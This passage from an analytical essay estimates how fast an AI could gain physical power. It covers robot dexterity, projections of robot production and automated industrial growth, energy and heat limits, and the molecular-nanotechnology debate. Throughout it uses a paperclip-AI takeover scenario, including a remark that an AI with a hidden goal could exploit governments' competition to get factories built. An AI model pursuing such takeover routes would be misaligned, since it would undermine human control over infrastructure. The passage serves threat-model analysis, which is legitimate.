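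Brooks's case against humanoids is compatible with highly automated industry, but it does apply to the work that is hardest to standardize, such as installing equipment, finding faults and repairing machines in awkward places. A mechanic often has to reach behind a panel and find a loose part by feel.

Reliability matters a great deal in such work. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and the robot gets one try at each. A robot that succeeds at 99.5% of steps finishes about nine repairs in ten, while one that succeeds at 73%, like the best system in the touch experiments, finishes about one in 500. Real robots can often retry a failed step, but not if the failure broke a part, such as a bolt.

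The AI would depend on people even if they did only a small part of the work. If machines did 99% of the work in a steel industry, it would need only a hundredth as many workers for the same output. That would be an enormous economic change, but production would still stop if those workers left. An AI could try to eliminate the remaining human work by redesigning equipment so that a simple gripper can swap out whole modules, although people would probably have to build the first generation of that equipment.

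### Whether AI can shorten the research

A reader of Brooks's August essay asked whether AI might shorten his time scales to perhaps ten years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in all his earlier examples. History is a good reason for caution, but AI differs from those earlier technologies in that it can now do research, at least at a computer. Much of robotics is computer work, such as writing control software, running simulations and designing parts.

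Faster thinking can't shorten other parts of the research. A hand that has to last 10,000 hours needs about 14 months of continuous testing at normal wear. Testing 100 hands at once finds rare faults sooner, but it doesn't make any of them wear out faster. Suppose good hands are 10 to 20 years away, in line with Brooks's figure for new research ideas, and half of that time is spent building and testing hardware. Even infinitely fast thinking would then only halve the wait to between five and ten years, though that would still bring the date forward from 2036–2046 to 2031–2036.

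AI could help sooner with tasks that robots can already do under remote control. Salvador reports that 1X, which sells a home robot called NEO, offers owners remote human supervision for unfamiliar or complicated chores. Brooks counts this kind of help against the robots, and he is right to do so when judging whether they work by themselves today. But if a person can do a chore through a robot's cameras and motors, the robot's body is already good enough for that chore. The robot still needs better control, which is the part that progress in AI is most likely to supply.

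## How fast an automated industry could grow

If AI learned to control robots well enough for most manual work, someone would still have to make the robots. Building a million of them from motors, gears and batteries would take far longer than copying a program to a million computers, which a company can do in a day. How soon AI could gain power over matter therefore depends partly on how fast factories can multiply.

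### Robot production with people in charge

In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, and at that pace it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. They don't trust this trend, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Robotic arms have done useful factory work for decades. About 570,000 are sold each year, and production doubles roughly every eight years.

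Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks, making demand nearly unlimited and money no obstacle. They think six to nine months is realistic for building a new factory in China, where Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Most Western countries need two years or more for a new plant, though converting an existing car plant takes only six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

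Most robot parts are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year. That is enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them went into humanoids. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and a rush of demand could plausibly raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030.

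Wars show how much sudden demand can speed up production. US output of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War raised demand, and by a factor of 2.8 a year once it had. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. If a similar shock hit robotics at the end of 2027, this history would suggest production of 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030.

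Denain and Rivière's final estimate is lower, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Three million robots a year is almost 200 times the 2025 output. But even if each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, a year's production would add the labour of only 12 million workers. Billions of people do physical work, so an AI couldn't replace human labour with the robots of 2030.

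Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. They don't model superintelligent AI directing the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. Their estimate is therefore useful for the first few years of a build-up but is of little use after that.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, examines what happens when robots build robots. The title refers to rapid growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and expect the growth to have three stages.

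In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this guidance would make workers about twice as productive and that better-run organizations would triple output. Output would double again if desk workers moved to manual jobs after AI took over their work. Together, these factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten.

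That is probably too high. Some firms do better partly because they have better workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. The manual workforce also can't double in a country where most people already do manual work. But even a threefold gain would be enormous, and it wouldn't require better robots.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers, so growth no longer depends on the number of available workers. The network of factories as a whole must be able to make everything in it, including more factories, but no single robot has to copy itself. One factory can make motors while another makes the machine tools that cut the gears. The third stage uses tiny machines, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones, but it depends on whether anyone can develop molecular manufacturing.

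### How long the first doubling would take

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if cheap, capable AI controlled robots with today's hardware.

One method compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The paper gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip because all private US plant and equipment is worth about $27 trillion, but the ratio is the same.) If manufacturers made only factories and machines, they would need about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6) to match the value of those they already had.

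Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, so 2.1 years is somewhat optimistic. The ratio also ignores the cost of human labour, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for that. They expect very capable AI managers to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

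The last adjustment makes the largest difference and is the least certain. It relies on the gaps between average and excellent workers and firms, but a furnace or machine tool with a fixed top speed may not have that much room for improvement. Without this adjustment, the estimate would stay at around two years.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot might work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

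Davidson and Hadshar consider a doubling time of five months too short, for two reasons. First, the price of a robot includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If robots had to double in one year, the cost of a new set of factories would be spread over only that year's robots, so this part of each robot's cost would be ten times as high. Second, building factories in weeks rather than years would be extremely expensive. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. AI could also replace the human thinking that goes into making a robot, and if that thinking accounts for half the cost, the doubling time falls to about a year or less.

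Another weakness of this second calculation is that it values a robot's work at today's wages. That makes sense for the first few thousand robots, but if there were billions, an hour of labour would be worth much less. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

Their paper also gives two slightly different estimates. The main text puts the first doublings at around a year, while the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". The longer figure is easier to defend. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high, though people did much of that work.

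### Binder's calculation for the whole economy

The comparison between US manufacturing's output and its equipment leaves out the mines, power stations and lorries that supply the factories. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry.

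A single-industry example shows how the method works. Suppose an economy has $100 of plant, which produces $100 of goods a year. It uses $35 of those goods as materials and another $5 to replace worn-out plant. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining $60 becomes new plant. The economy then grows at a rate of 60% a year and, if new plant starts work immediately, doubles in about 14 months.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, does the same for 398 industries at once. The equation is

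x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. A gives the materials that each dollar of output uses up, D the equipment that wears out, B the equipment needed, and g the growth rate. Only one mix of industries allows everything to grow together at the highest possible rate, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. In that mix, machinery makes up about 16 times as large a share of the economy as it does today.

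The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder makes the calculation more realistic. Each row includes the conditions above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants keep current hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
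| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's headline figure of roughly a year is therefore close to a maximum for present methods. An economy that also raised people's living standards would grow more slowly, although his article gives a somewhat faster figure, 20 months, for one that reinvested half its output. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to leave people anything to consume, so the higher rows fit the paperclip scenario better.

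In Binder's series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time in the second row from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current plant hours. That is still very fast, but the change is significant, contrary to his article's claim that even such an increase wouldn't affect the growth rate much.

The result isn't specific to the United States. When Binder used data from 16 rich countries, leaving out two with unreliable figures, doubling times ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 years. Economic theory also supports the basic mechanism. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even if machines did no research, whereas automating research alone might not.

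The first doublings would take longer, because today's economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods to grow at the maximum rate. According to Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy production couldn't double within two years of full automation, even if people reinvested everything they could while keeping living standards constant. If people reinvested half of output and new plant took six months to come into use, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

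These figures all assume today's production methods. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and estimates a maximum growth rate of one doubling every four to eight months. Binder calls that part a grab bag of effects, each with its own uncertainties.

### From today's energy use to all the sunlight

Turning the planet into paperclips would take a huge amount of energy, so energy use is a convenient measure of how far industry would have to grow. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply in 2025 was more than 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts.

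The US Department of Energy's *Basic Research Needs for Solar Energy Utilization* (2005) puts the sunlight that strikes the Earth at 4.3 × 10²⁰ joules an hour, or about 120,000 terawatts. That is 6,000 times humanity's energy use, which would have to double about 12.5 times to match it.

The number of doublings depends little on the exact figure for sunlight. Explaining Science's *Solar Energy* (2019) gives an average of 170 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 87,000 terawatts in total. That is more than a quarter below the Department of Energy's figure, but it only lowers the number of doublings to about 12.

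Nobody could use all this sunlight, since most of it falls on the oceans and solar panels turn only part of it into electricity. Explaining Science calculates that panels covering 586,000 square kilometres, an area about 15% larger than Spain, could meet the world's energy needs. The Earth has about 250 times that much land, so doubling the panel area eight times would cover all of it.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Eight doublings (panels on all land) | 12.5 doublings (all sunlight) |
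|---|---|---|---|
| 41 years | Growth in energy supply in 2025, 1.7% | 330 years | 510 years |
| 6 years | Latest doubling in the number of robots | 48 years | 75 years |
| 2 years | Binder's rough figure for an economy without fossil fuels | 16 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar, and Binder | 8 years | 13 years |
| 6 weeks | Rats in good conditions | 11 months | 1.5 years |

At the current growth rate of energy use, the literal paperclip scenario is centuries away, much as Ng thought. If energy use doubled every year, the scenario could arrive about a decade after full automation. So it will seem absurdly remote to anyone who assumes industry will keep growing at its present pace, even if AI becomes very capable.

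The last row is a limit on what might be possible rather than a forecast. Davidson and Hadshar use rats as evidence that complicated things with brains can reproduce quickly. But rats eat food that other organisms have made and don't have to smelt metal, so their doubling time is weak evidence about factories.

A constant doubling time is also unrealistic. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate, because things usually get cheaper to make as people make more of them. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production, and they guess that robots would need between one and five. When robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, all 12.5 doublings take less than six years.

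Binder's slow start lengthens the timeline. If the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 2.3 years and each later one 20 months, eight doublings take about 17 years rather than eight years.

### Jobs and parts that machines can't yet replace

The fast rows of the table apply only if machines do nearly all the work of making more machines. Binder thinks a few remaining human tasks would make little difference. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects people to have found ways to automate the last tasks by then.

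Growing 20-fold takes only a little over four doublings. Eight doublings with the same workforce would require people to do at most 1/256 of the work. The argument also assumes that workers can switch jobs easily. If the task left to people is repairing complicated machinery, the limit may be the number of good mechanics, and a bookkeeper who loses a job to AI would need time to become one.

Binder is less worried about dexterity than Brooks is. He points out that amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Many of them also have a natural hand, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that intelligent control can make up for simple hardware.

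Economic data could show how close machines are to reproducing themselves. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes measuring what share of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. If that share approached 100% for machinery, machines would be making machines with almost no human labour.

Chips may be harder to multiply than machine tools. A reader of Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck, but still thought fairly fast growth was likely. The calculation treats the economy as closed, so it assumes that US plants could make the chips the country now imports. It also gives all buildings the same construction delay, which may be far too short for a chip plant that takes three to five years to build. Binder's result is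 more convincing for steel, machinery and power than for the computers that would control them.

### Minerals, fuel and waste heat

Iron and aluminium are easy to find in much larger quantities, since iron ore is abundant and aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Copper is harder, because the ore mined today averages about 0.5% copper, down from about 2% in 1900. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment for each tonne of copper. By then miners would be close to having to extract copper atoms scattered through ordinary rock, which takes far more energy.

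This would barely slow the first few doublings, because mining is only about 1% of output and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. But Binder's metal-by-metal estimates stop at a tenfold expansion, or 3.3 doublings, and covering the land with panels would take 256-fold growth, or eight doublings. Davidson and Hadshar reply that raw materials have never capped economic growth before, and they cite the human body as an example of what common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen can do. Both points are reasonable, but the second relies on technology that nobody has yet. Estimates for the later doublings therefore depend much more on future inventions than Binder's headline suggests.

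Oil would run short much sooner. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building four times today's stock of factories, buildings and equipment would use up most of the rest. If solar panels and batteries at 2030 prices replaced fossil fuels, an industry running its plants day and night would double in about 18 months instead of about 11.

The energy needed to make solar panels also limits growth. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a present-day silicon panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it. An economy powered by such panels couldn't double every six weeks, however good its robots were. Binder thinks much thinner panels, built to last one year instead of 25, could allow energy production to double within weeks. That design relies on components that nobody yet makes at scale.

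Waste heat would become a problem for people before it became one for machines. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. If industry doubled every year, six years of growth would raise energy use from 20 terawatts to 1,280, or about 2.5 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by around 3°C, so if the energy came from nuclear power or fossil fuels, its heat alone would eventually add nearly 2°C.

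Davidson and Hadshar treat energy as the main limit on the number of robots because using too much would make the planet uninhabitable. If industry released as much heat as the Earth receives from sunlight, the surface would be roughly 50°C hotter. Solar panels cause much less warming, since most of the sunlight they collect would have heated the ground anyway. People would have a good reason to stop before the planet became uninhabitable, but an AI that wanted only paperclips would care about the heat only once it interfered with production.

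### Permits and permission

In Binder's model, an economy whose plants ran day and night would double in about 17 months even if buildings took four years to complete. Construction time slows growth less than its length suggests because builders pay for materials gradually, so the average piece of material waits only about two years before the building is in use. Time spent on permits before construction begins ties up even less material.

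A government can also refuse a permit, which calculations about delays don't cover. Davidson and Hadshar say that people may choose not to automate physical work, or to stop industrial growth at some point. Binder expects regulations to slow growth but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one country banned automated factories, another could allow them and become far richer and better armed. If production doubled every year, a country that started two years earlier would produce four times as much.

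Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses why authoritarian states might expand industry faster and could win the industrial race even after losing the race to AGI.

These are strong incentives, but Binder goes too far when he says that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. At the start it would need advanced chips, precision reducers and machine tools, and only a few countries make the best of these. If those countries agreed to hold back, they could delay everyone else for years. Whether they would agree is a political question and can't be worked out from input-output tables. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder made a similar criticism, writing that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

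Fear of competitors could also help an AI with a hidden goal. It wouldn't need to build its factories in secret if governments wanted the same factories for medicine, housing and weapons. People would then supply the permits, the money and the first generation of robots.

### Industry starts later than software

Davidson and Hadshar accept an important part of the distance objection. They expect rapid industrial growth to begin after AI has started to speed up its own development, and to go more slowly at first. One reason is that robots take time to build. Another, which Dettmers also raises, is the cost of collecting data about physical work. Robot technology also improves more slowly than software. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robots take perhaps one to four years.

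Someone who expects machines to outthink people long before they can run a steelworks therefore agrees with the main advocates of the industrial explosion that intelligence will come first. The disagreement is about how long the gap lasts, and none of the growth calculations estimates that. Binder assumes full automation from the outset and says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

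That starting date matters more than the exact doubling time. If machines can do nearly all physical work by 2040, panels would cover the land in about 2057, using Binder's figures with a slow start and half of output reinvested. If full automation doesn't arrive until 2086, when Brooks's time scales suggested robots would finish reshaping the economy, the same growth would cover the land in about 2103. Changing the doubling time from one year to two delays coverage by only eight years.

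The most defensible objection is therefore that robots will take a long time to become good enough, not that industry will expand slowly afterwards. Even after full automation, an AI would have little industry of its own at first. In Binder's faster scenarios, the number of robots passes 20 million only around the fourth year. Until then, the new factories would rely heavily on power stations, mines and machine tools that people had built and could still shut down.

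## Whether AI could soon build machines molecule by molecule

Even if the number of factories doubled every year, they would take about eight years to cover the land with solar panels, and at first the factories would depend on power stations that people could switch off. Molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would position atoms or molecules, might remove both limits. An AI with this technology could gain power over matter without decades of factory building.

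In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an article on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence could make microscopic factories that double in number every hour. At that rate, a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, would multiply to a billion tonnes in less than four days. The machines would run short of energy or materials long before then. But if an AI could develop them within a few years, the time people take to build gearbox plants and chip plants would hardly matter.

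### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists usually make a substance by mixing enormous numbers of molecules and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would hold reactive molecules in the right positions so that only the intended reaction could happen. Chemistry directed by mechanical force in this way is called mechanosynthesis. Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks and hoping some join up, and mechanosynthesis to placing each brick by hand.

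Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts. Conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices, which would assemble them into products big enough to see, and these could include another factory.

Such a factory could be very productive because small machines work fast. An arm a million times shorter than another, moving at the same speed, can make a million times as many movements a second. Drexler calculates that each arm could carry out about a million reactions a second. If each reaction adds two carbon atoms, one arm would need about 800 million years to build a gram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. But an arm made of four million atoms could process its own weight in two seconds. The proposal therefore depends on making huge numbers of arms, and the only practical way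 to do that is for the machines to build more machines.

### Smalley's fat and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. In a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he named two problems with a robot that picks up atoms and puts them in place. He called the first "fat fingers". To control a reaction, the robot would need several fingers to hold all the atoms around the reaction site, but the fingers are also made of atoms and wouldn't fit. He called the second "sticky fingers", because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), Smalley said we would "never" see Drexler's robots.

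Drexler and Smalley argued directly in letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers that hold single atoms. His devices would position whole molecules, whose bonds keep their atoms in place without fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, also work without such fingers.

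Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. They can't build anything that is unstable in water, and living things never make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology relies on. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said that holding the reactants in position would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could reproduce some effects of a liquid. He also pointed out that chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors by depositing them from vapour. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

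Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was criticizing a design Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's argument about water may also have found little support. In a 2004 letter quoted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusion, but none had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis needs water. But Smalley's doubt about the length of the list was reasonable. Drexler could answer it only with calculations, since nobody had built the machines.

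The distance objection holds even if Smalley is wrong that assemblers are impossible, as long as they would take a very long time to build. Drexler himself wrote that they would require a large, coordinated engineering effort in several stages. He also quoted Smalley's remark that when scientists call something possible, they probably underestimate how long it will take, and that when they call it impossible, they are probably wrong. The first half of the remark fits Drexler quite well, since in 1995 his rough date for molecular manufacturing was 2015.

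### The attempt to build with diamond

Yudkowsky has often used machines built molecule by molecule to illustrate how a superintelligence could defeat humanity. In his scenario, the AI creates "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, spread around the world and attack everyone at once. "Diamondoid" here means made of something as strong and stiff as diamond. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase in 2021, and no scientist had used it in a paper.

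There had been real research on building with diamond, though, and a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked into what became of it. According to titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the main project was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They had a plan with four steps:

1. Show that mechanosynthesis with diamond works at all.
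2. Use it to assemble complex structures under a computer's control.
3. Run huge numbers of these operations in parallel.
4. Build a nanofactory that can make many products, including a copy of itself.

They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. They had less money than they wanted, and as far as titotal could tell, all the project's listed publications were theory or simulation.

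One of those papers examined what should be the simplest task, using a tool tip to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tip has to form a chemical bond with the pair and then break it at the right moment, whereas a bricklayer grips a brick by friction and then lets go. titotal compares the tip's task to gluing a brick to your hand, gluing the brick to a wall and then pulling your hand away, which may bring the brick with it.

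In the simulation, lowering the pair onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts, roughly the energy of one strong chemical bond. Withdrawing the tip took about 5 electronvolts if the pair stayed behind, and less if the pair came back off the surface with it. A tip with germanium atoms at the end failed to deposit the pair four times out of five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time. The paper also found that if two loaded tips met, they could fuse, or one could tear hydrogen atoms off the other. Either event would make a tip useless.

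A later paper disputed the failure rate. In its more advanced simulation, the germanium tip deposited the pair every time. titotal thought a perfect success rate was unlikely but didn't know enough about this kind of simulation to judge.

The tip's reliability matters a great deal because building a machine takes many placements. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a gear of Drexler's made of about 3,500 atoms. If it were built entirely from pairs of carbon atoms, it would take about 1,750 placements. A tip that worked 99.9% of the time would make a flawless gear in only about one attempt in six. To make a flawless gear nine times in ten, the tip could fail only once in about 17,000 placements. A practical design might tolerate or correct some errors, but a tip that fails four times in five would be hopeless.

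An experiment could have settled the question, but the project had only one experimental team. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticized Drexler's ideas in 2004 but thought the research was worth doing. His team started in 2008 and spent ten months trying to see the atoms on a diamond surface, but got only a few blurry images.

Moriarty told titotal that one problem was keeping the microscope's tip sharp. On silicon, a researcher can often repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare. The team had more success after switching to silicon, where they made a tiny switch that worked by mechanical force. This was a kind of mechanosynthesis, although the tip didn't place any atoms.

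The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s, and titotal found hardly any work on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if they are possible at all. In 1999, Yudkowsky had expected them by 2010.

Other ways of building at this scale have made more progress. Chemists can fold DNA into boxes and other shapes, and one team used a DNA robot to target tumours in mice. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and releases it, powered by changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the inventors of molecular machines. But in 2023 Moriarty said nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with the kind of microscope tip his team used. That was 33 years after IBM researchers spelled out the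 company's name in single atoms.

Yudkowsky commented under titotal's essay that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" (held together by strong bonds in which atoms share electrons) instead of "diamondoid". He had noticed that "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of a method for building diamond. His scenario doesn't require diamond, so Moriarty's difficulties are evidence against one material and one method. They are also evidence of how hard such work is in general, because theorists had published about a dozen papers before an experimenter discovered that he couldn't see the surface clearly.

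### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-copying molecular machines already exist. Some algae are a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes read instructions copied from their DNA and can build almost any protein. Cells also use proteins to make other materials, such as bone and lignin, the stiff substance in wood.

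Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a good designer could do much better than nature. The forces that fold a protein into shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. They think evolution relied on weak materials because it works by small random changes. A small change to a loosely folded protein often produces a slightly different protein that still works, whereas a small change to a rigid structure usually produces nothing useful. Evolution also can't easily produce a part that is useless until it is complete, but an engineer can. This may be why the freely rotating wheel is one of the first machines people think of but seems to have evolved only three times.

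This suggests a route that avoids Moriarty's problem. An AI would start with proteins, which laboratories can already make to order, use them to build better tools, and use those tools to build with stronger materials. Drexler suggested something similar to Smalley in 2003. titotal doubts that it would help much, because a protein tool still has to stop the tips from sticking, and proteins are floppy and constantly shaking. Muireall, a commenter on titotal's essay, added that stiffness was diamond's main attraction. Without it, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the machine needs other machines to repair it and clear up its mistakes, which makes it much more like a cell.

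Cells are good evidence that molecular machines can multiply quickly, but they don't show that such machines could take over the planet. Algae have long been able to double daily, but they haven't covered the Earth in a thick layer because other organisms eat them and they run out of nutrients such as iron. Algae also make only more algae, whereas a paperclip AI would need machines that multiply, follow its instructions, and produce steel or another material it would accept for paperclips.

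Few participants in this debate now claim that machines better than cells are impossible. titotal thinks it more than 95% likely that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist. Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster, replied to titotal that a general-purpose nanofactory made of any material was 95% likely to be possible. They disagree about how long it would take to develop one. Kokotajlo gave a "wild guess" of 50% that a million superintelligences would manage it within a few years, while titotal thought they probably wouldn't.

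### Proteins designed by AI

The protein route depends on predicting how new proteins will behave. A forum essay, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, argues that an AI couldn't do this well enough by thought alone. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time because engineers have already tested every chip on it, but nobody has tested the parts of a new molecular machine. An AI couldn't simply simulate them either, because exact simulations of large molecules are far beyond any computer.

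Yudkowsky answered that in 2008 people had told him even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. DeepMind has since built AlphaFold 2, which is well below human level in most respects but predicts the shapes of most natural proteins from their sequences. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't predict. But other commenters noted that AlphaFold 2 still makes many errors on some kinds of protein, and that predicting how proteins interact is harder than predicting their shapes. AlphaFold 2 also learned from a database of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades collecting, and no similar database exists for machines that nobody has built.

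AI can now both predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. In the main experiment, described by 羅 (2026) in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. GPT-6.2 wrote programs that designed shapes to fit. A specialized model then chose the amino acids that would make up each protein, and other specialized models picked the best candidates. The company Onava made 322 of them, and 35, or about 11%, bound to their targets. The number of successes per target ranged from 1 to 18.

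凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this with RFdiffusion, a specialized design tool whose original paper reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model beat RfDiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8%, though nobody has yet made those designs in a laboratory. GPT-6.2 did much better at the easier task of choosing new amino acids for parts of existing antibodies, where 128 of 182 designs bound to their target.

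An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance that at least one will. ATP synthase, the rotating machine that produces most of a cell's chemical fuel, consists of 29 protein chains. Suppose an engineer wanted 29 new proteins that each bind to a different target. At the same success rate, about 1,400 tests, less than five times as many as OpenAI and Onava ran, would give a 90% chance of finding all 29.

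But a collection of 29 binders wouldn't be a machine. Binding means that one molecule sticks to another, which is close to Smalley's complaint that fingers would stick too well. A working part also has to let go at the right time, move, or cause a reaction, and all the parts have to work together. The Onava experiment measured only binding. As 羅 notes, nobody has yet checked whether the new proteins are stable, also stick to other things, or have any useful effect in living tissue. OpenAI plans to test some of this next. It has shown that a general-purpose AI can design simple molecular parts, though laboratory tests were still needed to find out which designs worked.

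### How many experiments a superintelligence would need

The disagreement about dates is therefore mostly about experiments. Faster thinking doesn't speed up a chemical reaction or a protein test, just as it doesn't speed up wear tests on robot hands.

The research group Epoch AI argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have studied this question far too little. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI separates two claims in such forecasts. It finds the first, that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, quite plausible. The second, that enough brilliant AI workers could then invent almost anything in a few years, depends on how hard the particular technology is, and hardly anyone has tried to work this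 out.

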